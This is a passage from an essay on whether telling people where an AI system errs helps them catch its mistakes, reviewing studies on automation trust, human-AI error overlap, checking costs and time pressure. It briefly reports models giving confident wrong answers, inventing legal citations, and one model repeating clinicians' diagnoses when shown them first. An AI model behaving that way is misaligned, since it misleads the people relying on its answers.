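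Whether this was failed recognition or misplaced expectation depends on what the drivers still believed about the car when the obstacle appeared, and nobody asked them just beforehand. If half an hour of faultless driving had persuaded them that the car could detect obstacles after all, they no longer believed the lesson, and the first premise failed. If they still believed the lesson but did not connect it with the bag in front of them, the second premise failed.

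Victor and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that trust built up by driving may override training. The interviews mostly support them. Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed after the lesson said they had realized too late that they needed to act, but they may have realized it because the car wasn't braking, without recalling the lesson. At least two drivers instead said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers said that hitting the object in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

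A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also suggests that drivers can see a hazard and still be slow to respond to it. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later at Level 2 than when they drove themselves. They showed no comparable delay in looking at the hazards, apart from one result that the researchers think may be due to chance.

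On the Swedish track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, which shows that people can recognize a failure they have learned about and act within a few seconds. But a driver who recognizes it a second too late still crashes.

### Errors that chatbot users don't remark on

Chatbot users rarely face a three-second deadline, and their replies sometimes show whether they noticed an error. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, when it ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

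That figure overstates how much users miss. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, before seeing any answer, so had no opportunity to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. Silence doesn't prove that a user missed the failure, either. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the conversation ends abruptly. Someone who spots a wrong answer may just close the window. Their definition of failure also includes answers that contain no factual error but miss what the user wanted.

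The pattern closest to failed recognition is the "confidence trap", in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Such answers often include precise details and real-sounding sources. Users were most likely to object openly in conversations about software development, where Potts and Sudhof point out that mistakes are easy to verify and many users are experts. This suggests that people notice errors when the work makes them obvious, as when a program won't run.

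To find out whether newer models fail in the same way, the researchers gave 2,000 of the original opening messages to four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still "invisible". No user read these answers, so the test doesn't show whether people notice the errors of newer models. But because failures are now much rarer, a user who is suspicious as often as before will be wrong about more of the answers she suspects, as in the example of the 2% region.

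### A general warning against a particular answer

Suppose a user knows that a chatbot is bad at questions about foreign pensions, recognizes that her question is one of these, and then reads a clear, detailed and confident answer. She now has two kinds of evidence, the AI's record on such questions and the answer itself. She can reasonably consider both, but the answer has to be very good evidence to outweigh the record.

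In the running example, the AI is right about 30% of the cases in its failure region, so the odds that any one answer is right are 3 to 7. The person is right 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. For the AI's answer to become the better bet, it must have some feature that is at least seven times as common among right answers as among wrong ones:

(3/1) ÷ (3/7) = 7

Fluency is unlikely to help people much in recognizing a wrong answer, because an LLM can write its wrong answers in much the same style as its right ones. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones sound confident, then a confident tone raises that chance to only 31%.

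People often give an AI's answer in a particular case more weight than what they know about where it errs. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Suresh, Lao and Liccardi had people compare the sizes of large crowds and identify similar-looking animals, with recommendations from a machine-learning system. People accepted wrong recommendations even on tasks that they got right most of the time. So did people who knew a lot about machine learning, and people who had information that the system wasn't confident in its prediction, even though a sign of low confidence is more specific than a warning about a whole class of cases.

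Suresh and colleagues gave people information about an AI system's training data, design, performance and recommendation. Each kind of information led people to follow the system's recommendations more often, whether those recommendations were right or wrong.

In *From Use to Oversight*, researchers gave 48 people different descriptions of an AI assistant before they used it to write cover letters. The assistant occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. People whose description led them to think about the system's structure understood it better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The description concerned how the assistant worked, so the study didn't test the effect of knowing where it errs. Still, many people could have spotted errors of this kind themselves, and understanding the system better didn't make participants more watchful.

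A persuasive conversation can also outweigh a poor record. This seems to have happened with many people in Jones and colleagues' first experiment whose assistant had been wrong every time.

The content of an answer can sometimes help people recognize an error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people answer factual questions with ChatGPT and found that people treated inconsistencies in its explanations as a sign of unreliability. People also looked for sources to check the details, and were less likely to rely on wrong answers when those sources contained helpful information. Looking for inconsistencies works only if the wrong answer contradicts itself, and a fluent one may not. A source provides evidence from outside the answer, so someone who recognizes a question as risky will probably benefit more from opening the source than from rereading the answer.

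## When people are weak where the AI is weak

A doctor who recognizes that her patient is in the classifier's failure region still needs a better answer than the classifier's. In the running example she has one, since she is right about 75% of the cases in the region and the AI is right about 30%. But suppose that she, too, is right about only 30% of them. If she overrides the AI throughout the region, her overall accuracy is:

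0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

She would have scored the same 82% by accepting every answer, so her perfect knowledge of the region is worth nothing. Overriding throughout a region pays only if the person's accuracy there is higher than the AI's. At 50% she would reach 86% overall, and at 20% she would fall to 80%, below what she would get without the warning. (On a yes-or-no question she could also answer the opposite of whatever the AI predicts, which is a special case with its own difficulties.)

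Unchanged reliance is therefore not always a mistake. If a researcher taught this doctor about the region and she still accepted the same predictions, the researcher might conclude that the lesson had failed, even though the doctor had nothing to gain by acting on it. The people who took the exam lessons may have been in a similar position, since GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than they were.

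To apply the condition, people have to compare their own accuracy with the AI's. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that people do this poorly even when they have both figures. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, and then gave a final answer. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants how accurate they and each adviser were. Participants still gave their own judgments too much weight and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each trial. They did so even though each adviser's accuracy was stable, which meant they didn't have to account for an adviser being less accurate on some kinds of case.

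### Warnings on exactly the right cases

The experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes close to isolating this premise, because participants didn't have to remember a lesson or recognize a case. The 225 participants, US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorted satellite images into ten types of landscape, or identified ten species of bird. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers and were told it was 90% accurate, and the rest also saw behaviour descriptions, such as a statement that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case.

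The AI was simulated, and each participant saw 30 cases. The AI made one error on the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten cases, the only ones shown with descriptions, came from two failure regions, and the AI was right on two of five in one region and one of five in the other. Its real accuracy was therefore 73%. The researchers wanted an AI that people would think worth using, but a task in which its accuracy was truly 90% would have been too long.

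| | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 40% accurate on | Reviews under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| AI 20% accurate on | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |
| Overall gain from AI with descriptions, compared with working alone | 14 points | No significant difference | 8 points |
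| Effect of descriptions on the cases they covered | None detected | None detected | Clear gain on woodpeckers, none detected on wrens |

In the satellite study, people working alone were about 90% accurate, so those with the AI could spot its mistakes themselves and had little need for a warning.

The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People without the AI did well on them, people who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse, and people who also saw the descriptions did well. The descriptions seem to have kept people from giving up their own correct answers when the AI was wrong.

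For the hotel reviews, almost all of the gain came from the 20 ordinary cases. On these, people with descriptions were about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, while people who saw only the AI's answers were about 13 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions made people rely more on the AI where it was good, because an AI seems more dependable when its errors are confined to known groups. People may instead have assumed that unmarked cases were safe. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that descriptions increased reliance is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the only significant differences the paper reports on ordinary cases are between having the AI and not having it.

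Descriptions made no difference to participants' ratings of the AI's helpfulness, their trust in it or their willingness to use it again. The groups were small, with at most 25 people judging five cases of each kind, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. In a later analysis, participants with descriptions started level with those who saw only the AI's answers and improved by about 18 points over the 30 cases. Some of them may have needed practice to learn how to use the descriptions.

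### The reversal puzzle

A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on 80% of them. A participant who reversed the AI's answer on these reviews and accepted it on the rest would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any of the text. But the descriptions made no detectable difference on the reviews with many exclamation marks, and overall accuracy stayed below the 73% that people would have got by accepting every AI answer.

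Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions weren't actionable enough, because people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. People may have felt that way, but there were only two possible answers. If the AI was 20% accurate on reviews with exclamation marks, reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. People's failure to do this is puzzling mostly for those reviews. On the short reviews, reversing the AI would have been right 60% of the time, barely better than the 56% that people managed alone on all reviews.

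One possible explanation is that people took the warning as a reason to ignore the AI and trust their own reading. When the AI disagrees with them, ignoring it and reversing it lead to the same answer. The two strategies differ only when the AI agrees. Suppose a reader who is right 56% of the time thinks a review is genuine, and an AI that is right 20% of the time thinks so too. If their errors are independent, the odds that the review is genuine are:

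(56/44) × (20/80) ≈ 0.32

That is a probability of about 24%, so the reader should answer "fake". She has to give up her own opinion because a bad adviser shares it, which is odd even if it is correct. The conversations that Jones and colleagues studied don't show whether people do this. Their always-wrong assistant agreed with each participant in two of the first four conversations, but they report persuasion rates only for disagreements.

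People can bet against a bad adviser when the task makes this easy. Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, had 26 people watch three fictional financial advisers predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Participants bet for or against the adviser before each prediction and saw the outcome afterwards. Most of them clearly learned to use the errors of the adviser who was right 25% of the time, and they bet for him in only 23% of trials. That was still too often, since they should always have bet against him. They were also slightly more willing to bet for the adviser who was right 75% of the time than to bet against this one.

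Participants in that experiment could bet for or against the prediction before seeing it, so they had no competing opinion about it. A reviewer had to work out that she should reverse the model's answer, then do so for a text she had just read. A warning that the opposite answer is right 80% of the time would probably work better than one that the model is 20% accurate. If a developer knew that a yes-or-no classifier was right only 20% of the time, they could reverse its output before anyone saw it. This is one reason to think the puzzle is more informative about human reasoning than about deployed systems.

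When a question has many possible answers, people can't correct the AI by reversing its answer. If the AI chooses among ten bird species, is right about 20% of some group of birds, and has its errors spread evenly over the other nine species, each of those nine has only about a 9% chance of being right. The AI's answer is still the best guess for someone who knows nothing about birds. With *k* possible answers and evenly spread errors, a random alternative is more likely to be right than the AI's answer only if the AI's accuracy is below 1/*k*.

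A warning can avoid this problem by naming the likely confusion. Some of the descriptions stated that the model confused two classes 80% of the time, so anyone who saw one of those classes in the AI's answer could switch to the other. This may have helped with the woodpeckers, or the warning may just have made people look at the bird again. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. For wrens, switching would have been right at most 60% of the time.

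### How often people and AI fail together

Whether people are stronger where an AI is weak depends partly on how often both err on the same cases. A 1986 experiment, described in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), gives reason to expect some overlap. Researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are harder than others and cause errors even in systems that work in different ways. Similarly, breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

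The largest recent comparison found considerable overlap between human and AI errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, attempts at deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three people working without help were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The committees were right about 76% of the time when Sonnet was right, but only 37% of the time when it was wrong. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

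Those rates can be applied to the running example, where the AI is right on 30% of its failure region. People like these would be right there on:

0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49

They would still do better to override the AI, but overall accuracy would rise from 82% to about 86% instead of 91%. In regions where the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, they would do better to accept its answers, even if it does much worse there than elsewhere. These figures are rough. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models find hard, and the pattern varied by subject. Committees were relatively often right when the models were wrong in detecting deception, but on bias and fairness the models often got right what the committees got wrong.

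Seeing an AI's suggestions seems to make people's errors more like the AI's. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. On the items Sonnet had got wrong working alone, committee accuracy fell from 37% to 21%. When Google's Gemini instead divided up the task and filled in most of the parts, accuracy on the items Gemini had got wrong fell from 36% to 22%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause. If the effect is real, a doctor who uses her unaided record to decide whether to override an AI will overestimate how well she can do after seeing its answer.

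Raters who saw three candidates and picked one did worse than chance when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right. They chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a set of items about lying and 16% on a set about values. Nobody had told them which answer Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answers it preferred apparently appealed to people too.

Human and AI errors don't always overlap this much. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares two specially trained language models, working together, with the majority vote of 48 senior experts on 89 pitches for management research. The experts were right on 39% of the pitches that the models got wrong and 43% of those that the models got right, so the two sets of errors were almost unrelated. The experts did poorly where the models failed because they did poorly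 overall. They were right on 37 pitches, while the models were right on 56. Replacing all the models' answers with the experts' would have corrected 13 errors and introduced 32.

People can also correct many of an AI's errors even when their own errors overlap with it. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals count, on their own cases, how often the clinician errs alone, the model errs alone, and both err together. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, these figures are 8%, 6% and 1.5%. The shared errors are about twice as common as chance predicts, and Amoei and colleagues would reject the model for that reason. Yet the clinicians are right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong, or 80%. A hospital deciding whether to warn its doctors about a failure region needs to know how accurate the doctors are inside that region, and it can't learn this from a correlation across all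 cases.

People may also not notice how much of an AI's information they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own and so count the shared part twice. In this model, a person with an AI can outperform both the person and the AI alone only if their information does not overlap too much. As the overlap grows, this happens for a narrower range of AI abilities. A weak AI makes the person perform worse, and a very strong one performs better without the person.

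### Somewhere else to turn

A warning can still help people who can't do better than the AI if they can do something besides accept or override its answer. If the doctor who is right in 30% of the region's cases uses the warning to identify them and passes them to a colleague who is right in 75%, overall accuracy returns to 91%. In the game with Marvin, the "Compute" button was a perfect version of this option.

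She could also decline to answer. Let *G* be the benefit of a right answer and *L* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with leaving the question open. If the best available answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worthwhile only if:

p > L / (G + L)

If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, a doctor should answer only when she is at least 50% sure, so if her best answer is right 30% of the time, she should say that she doesn't know. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, she should answer only when she is at least 90% sure.

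AI advice seems to make people much less willing to say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers chose partly because it nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the experiments without payment for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100.

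Paying for accuracy restored only a little of the caution. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining, with a reminder on every question. Paid participants with the AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment. Paid participants without the AI declined 41% of the time. At the published rates, people with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

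Nobody told the participants that the AI was bad at questions like these, so this doesn't show that people who know where an AI errs won't abstain. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how LLMs fail would help. But the result suggests that an "I don't know" button won't help much by itself. A fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, and a warning has to overcome that feeling as well as any trust in the AI.

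The AI could abstain instead, so that no wrong answer appears. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this in a series of personal finance decisions. The AI withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions, and its advice on the others was always sound. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the remaining advice than similar people whose AI always gave advice. People who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less, so abstaining on some cases can lead them to reject good advice on others. Abstaining also doesn't improve the person's own answer. If the AI abstains throughout the failure region and the doctor is right about 30% of the cases there, accuracy is 82% again, unless she asks someone else because the AI gave no answer.

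It matters whom a person asks for a second opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions alongside an AI's recommendation relied on it less when it was wrong, except when the second opinions supposedly came from another AI and mostly agreed with the first. Agreement between AIs is weak evidence that they are right, because a second model is more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistake. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more closely correlated (0.60) than those of people and models (0.41).

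Amoei and colleagues recommend sending cases where the clinician and model disagree to a second clinician who judges independently. This resembles the tiebreaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, but it won't catch cases where the clinician and model make the same mistake. If the clinician knows a patient is in a failure region, she has reason to ask for a second opinion even when the model agrees with her. She should also ask for it before revealing her own answer. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model that saw the clinician's diagnoses first repeated all of them in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

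## Effort, divided attention and time pressure

The fourth premise of the argument is that the doctor thinks getting a second opinion or reading the chart properly is worth the effort. Even if she remembers the warning, recognizes that it applies to the patient and could do better than the classifier, she may decide that she has better uses for five minutes.

### Remembering, watching and checking

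"Cognitive load", often blamed when someone fails to act on a warning, covers three different burdens. The user has to remember the AI's failure regions, which gets harder as their number grows. She has to watch every case for signs that it belongs to one of them. And when she suspects an answer is wrong, she has to check it.

Easing one of these burdens may not ease the others. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment could see their lessons but still had to match each question to one. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions appeared on the cases they covered, but participants still had to judge the review or bird themselves. Checking gets easier only if the task itself changes, for example if the AI links to a source the user can open.

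### What a check is worth

Let *p* be the AI's error rate on a suspect kind of case, *q* the chance that a check corrects an error, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays on average if:

p·q·L > c

Suppose the AI errs on 40% of the cases in a region, a check corrects 30% of those errors, an error loses 10 units of value and a check uses 0.5. Checking a case then saves 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 units on average, for a net gain of 0.7.

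But the user has to find the region's cases first. If *s* is the region's share of all cases and *w* the cost of watching one case, watching pays only if:

s·(p·q·L − c) > w

For a region covering 5% of cases, the left side is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. Watching for the region is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 7% of the time a check takes. If a check takes five minutes, the limit is 21 seconds per case. Glancing at a patient's age and blood pressure is quicker than that, so this doctor should watch for the region. If a check takes 30 seconds, the limit is about two seconds, and a user who has to think about whether a question fits a description will soon exceed it.

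These figures assume that the user spots every case in the region and suspects no others. Suppose instead that she spots half of them and wrongly suspects 5% of the cases outside the region, where the AI errs only 2% of the time. Each unnecessary check loses 0.44 units on average, and there are enough of them to turn the gain of 0.035 into a small loss, even if watching for the region takes no effort. The gain also disappears if checking leads her to replace more than about 12% of the AI's right answers in the region with wrong ones.

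A region that covers 1% of cases and is otherwise the same is worth only 0.007 units per case, so a long list of rare regions may not be worth the attention it takes. Someone else may be able to monitor these regions with less effort, though. A program that identified the 5% region perfectly would be worth 3,500 units over 100,000 cases, and a developer would have to build it only once.

It can therefore be rational to know where an AI errs and do nothing about it. That does not show that people neglect such knowledge for this reason. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied the effort of checking, the reward for being right or the time available. These experiments did not test what people do when they know where an AI errs, so any conclusion about that is an inference.

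### Cheaper checks and better pay

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the cost-benefit account with mazes. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed route, either as a highlighted path or as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

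People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on hard ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that the path saves little work on an easy maze because the maze is easy to solve anyway, but on a hard maze, following the path to see if it crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the exit. The list of directions, which people had to trace square by square, led to more over-reliance than the path and seemed no better than the answer alone.

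The researchers then made errors as obvious as they could by turning the path blue wherever it continued beyond a crossed wall. Nobody in that group of 15 accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, and the blue line was close to a direct statement that the AI was wrong, but the result suggests that people will reject a wrong answer when seeing the error takes almost no effort.

In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. The effect was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no difference. In the same study, highlighting the path made answers easier to check and seems to have helped more than the higher bonus, with an effect of 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36).

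If the AI errs on one maze in five, even a perfect check earns an average of only 0.2 cents when the bonus is 1 cent, and 10 cents when it is 50 cents. At the studies' usual pay of $12 an hour, people earn those sums in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds, so someone interested only in money would hardly check a maze for the lower bonus.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. Their results support this, but people can check more when they have more reason to and still check far too little. The experiments also kept people from learning where the AI erred. The researchers spread its errors across mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that nobody would notice a pattern, and they didn't state its accuracy.

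In the formula, a warning that raises a user's estimate of *p* from 5% to 40% makes a check eight times as valuable, as would an eightfold increase in the reward. If people respond to both in the same way, the modest effect of a 50-fold bonus suggests that warnings may have only a modest effect too. But people may respond more strongly to warnings, because being told that an answer is probably wrong may worry them more than a small bonus attracts them.

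### Several tasks at once

When a doctor is also answering the phone and writing a discharge letter, monitoring an AI takes attention that those tasks need. In research on automation, *complacency* means monitoring a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

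Automation bias leads people to miss problems that an imperfect decision aid fails to point out and to follow the aid's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

This suggests that telling people about the problem is unlikely to solve it. But the review predates today's AI advisers, and a lesson that fails to prevent a bias can still reduce it. Describing particular cases to watch for also leaves the user with much less to monitor than a general instruction to be vigilant.

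Some complacency may be a sensible use of limited attention. If the doctor's other tasks matter more than the gain of 0.035 units per case, she is right to neglect the classifier. But Parasuraman and Manzey give attention a central role in complacency, and a lapse of attention isn't always a decision. A doctor who never notices the blood-pressure reading hasn't considered whether checking it is worth the effort. A larger reward might make her more watchful in general, but she couldn't respond to the stakes of a particular case if she didn't notice the reading.

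### Working against the clock

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people act as doctors to sick aliens. Participants worked out the best medicine for each alien from its symptoms and its own set of logical rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 and the inferior one 0.5. Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

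In the second of two experiments, 316 people treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The table omits a group that got a random mixture of the three kinds of help.

| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers | Seconds per alien without timers | Seconds per alien with timers |
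|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| AI's answer shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

When the AI's answer came first, the timers raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Whether this was a mistake depends on what the work is for. At these average speeds, a person would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. The total score would rise from about 12 points to 22, and the points missed from under 4 to nearly 8. That is worthwhile if there is a long queue and errors do little harm, but not if each missed point does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a point scored does good.

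The first experiment, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. The same participants worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. Over-reliance on an answer shown first rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The difference may have been small because people who had worked with a timer kept working in much the same way without one, though practice could explain some of their extra speed. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned a quick way of doing the task and kept to it, even if it made them less accurate.

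Time pressure can make people rely less on an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people tasks that involved spatial reasoning or estimating counts. People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. The researchers varied the time for each stage separately. People were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of having less time before the first answer depended on the task.

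Most of these results fit the explanation that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they see it first and their own if they have committed to one. Over-reliance also rose somewhat among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, but they were short of time at both stages, so their first answers may have been worse. If the explanation is right, a busy doctor who sees the AI's prediction as soon as she opens a record would find it hard to use what she knows about its errors. Swaroop and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because no participant knew where the AI tended to err. The AI was equally likely to be right for every kind of alien, and the researchers made easy and hard puzzles look alike.

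### Habit and speed

Programmers using current AI tools also hand over more of the work when time is short. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The developers could use any AI tools, and most often used Claude and ChatGPT.

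The researchers recorded the developers' screens and keystrokes and divided the work into steps. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If a developer took *n* steps and would have needed *m* without AI, the score is:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Someone who takes 100 steps instead of 150 has a score of 0.33. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451, and those with four hours averaged 0.308 (p = 0.018). Those with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four. The two groups took almost the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but those with more time took more steps of their own (157 compared with 132).

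Padmakumar and colleagues designed the study to test their score, and they treated it as known that time pressure increases reliance. None of their other measures, including the share of code that came from the AI, differed significantly between the groups. A high score also doesn't show that developers over-relied on the AI, because it may have correctly done the work they gave it.

To see what developers had lost by relying on AI, the researchers asked each one ten questions about how their own program worked. They singled out a group who had relied heavily on AI and answered poorly. In four of the seven survey responses from this group, developers said they knew how to do the task themselves but had used the tool out of habit or to finish faster. Interviews showed that some hadn't realized their program contained certain features, and that others had asked for a "typical" version of a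 feature and never checked the result. The researchers call the interviews anecdotal, and four survey responses can't show how common these reasons are.

They do illustrate how a warning might fail. In the cost-benefit account, people weigh up whether to check each time, and a warning corrects one of the numbers they use. Someone who opens the tool out of habit may not weigh anything up, so a better estimate of *p* may not change what they do. Trust was barely correlated with how much these developers handed over (r = −0.07), but 35 of the 40 rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation to measure.

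### From suspicion to checking

A warning can also make people suspicious without making them check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organizations offer to the public. It distinguishes between scepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance. A sceptical person may not verify the answer, or may verify it and still miss the error.

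They classify all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. No study examines both scepticism and verification, so none can show whether one leads to the other. None varied the subject of the answers to test whether people scrutinize answers more on error-prone subjects.

The limited evidence suggests that general suspicion has little effect on how people rely on AI. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The closest to direct evidence that people can be suspicious without checking is a 2026 study led by Chang Liu, in which 77 people did everyday tasks with a language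 model whose answers contained planted errors. One pattern typical of people who relied too much on the model was hesitating over false information and then accepting it.

Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about information on where an AI tends to fail. Their main example, and the only study in their table that gave people descriptions of where the AI fails, is Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. They overstate its results when they credit the descriptions with improving verification and appropriate reliance in all three tasks. The descriptions clearly helped on only one of the six kinds of case they covered, and the experiment did not record whether people checked anything.

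The review's other promising example is the source citation, which reduces *c*. Explanations, by contrast, may make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to check.

### Whose loss is it?

Whether neglect is rational depends on who bears the loss. In the example above, the effort of a check counts as a loss of 0.5 units, and the check prevents an average loss of 1.2. If the doctor bears all of that loss, she should check. If she bears less than about 42% of it and the patient bears the rest, the effort outweighs her share of the loss prevented. Her neglect may then be rational for her and still be wrong, because the patient would want her to check.

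Organizations can shift losses in the same way. An airline that puts a disclaimer on its chatbot leaves customers to do the checking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Such rulings give companies a reason to reduce errors or make checking easier, but they do less to make customers check and might even make checking seem less necessary.

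Neglect is also a mistake if people misjudge the numbers. With the other figures unchanged, a check is worthwhile only if the AI errs on more than about 17% of the region's cases. Suppose a doctor has read in the manual that the rate is 40%, but her recent good experience makes it feel like 10%. She will skip checks that she would think worthwhile if she believed the manual. If she never checks, she may never find out that her estimate is too low.

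Saving effort does not explain all of people's misjudgments. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, declining to answer took no more work than answering, yet people with access to a bad AI rarely declined, which suggests that they overestimated their chance of being right.

Lawyers who file invented citations are harder for the rational account to explain, because much of the loss falls on them. Courts in several countries have penalized them for failing to check, and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse. Suppose that one AI-supplied citation in 100 is invented, that looking up a citation always reveals whether it is real, and that filing an invented one costs the lawyer $5,000. Each check then takes a few minutes and saves the lawyer $50 on average. Yet a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite listed 1,434 cases involving AI-invented material by May 2026. The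 count doesn't include lawyers who caught the problem in time, and it can't show how many of the others knew that chatbots invent citations.

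## When a warning about some cases lowers trust in all

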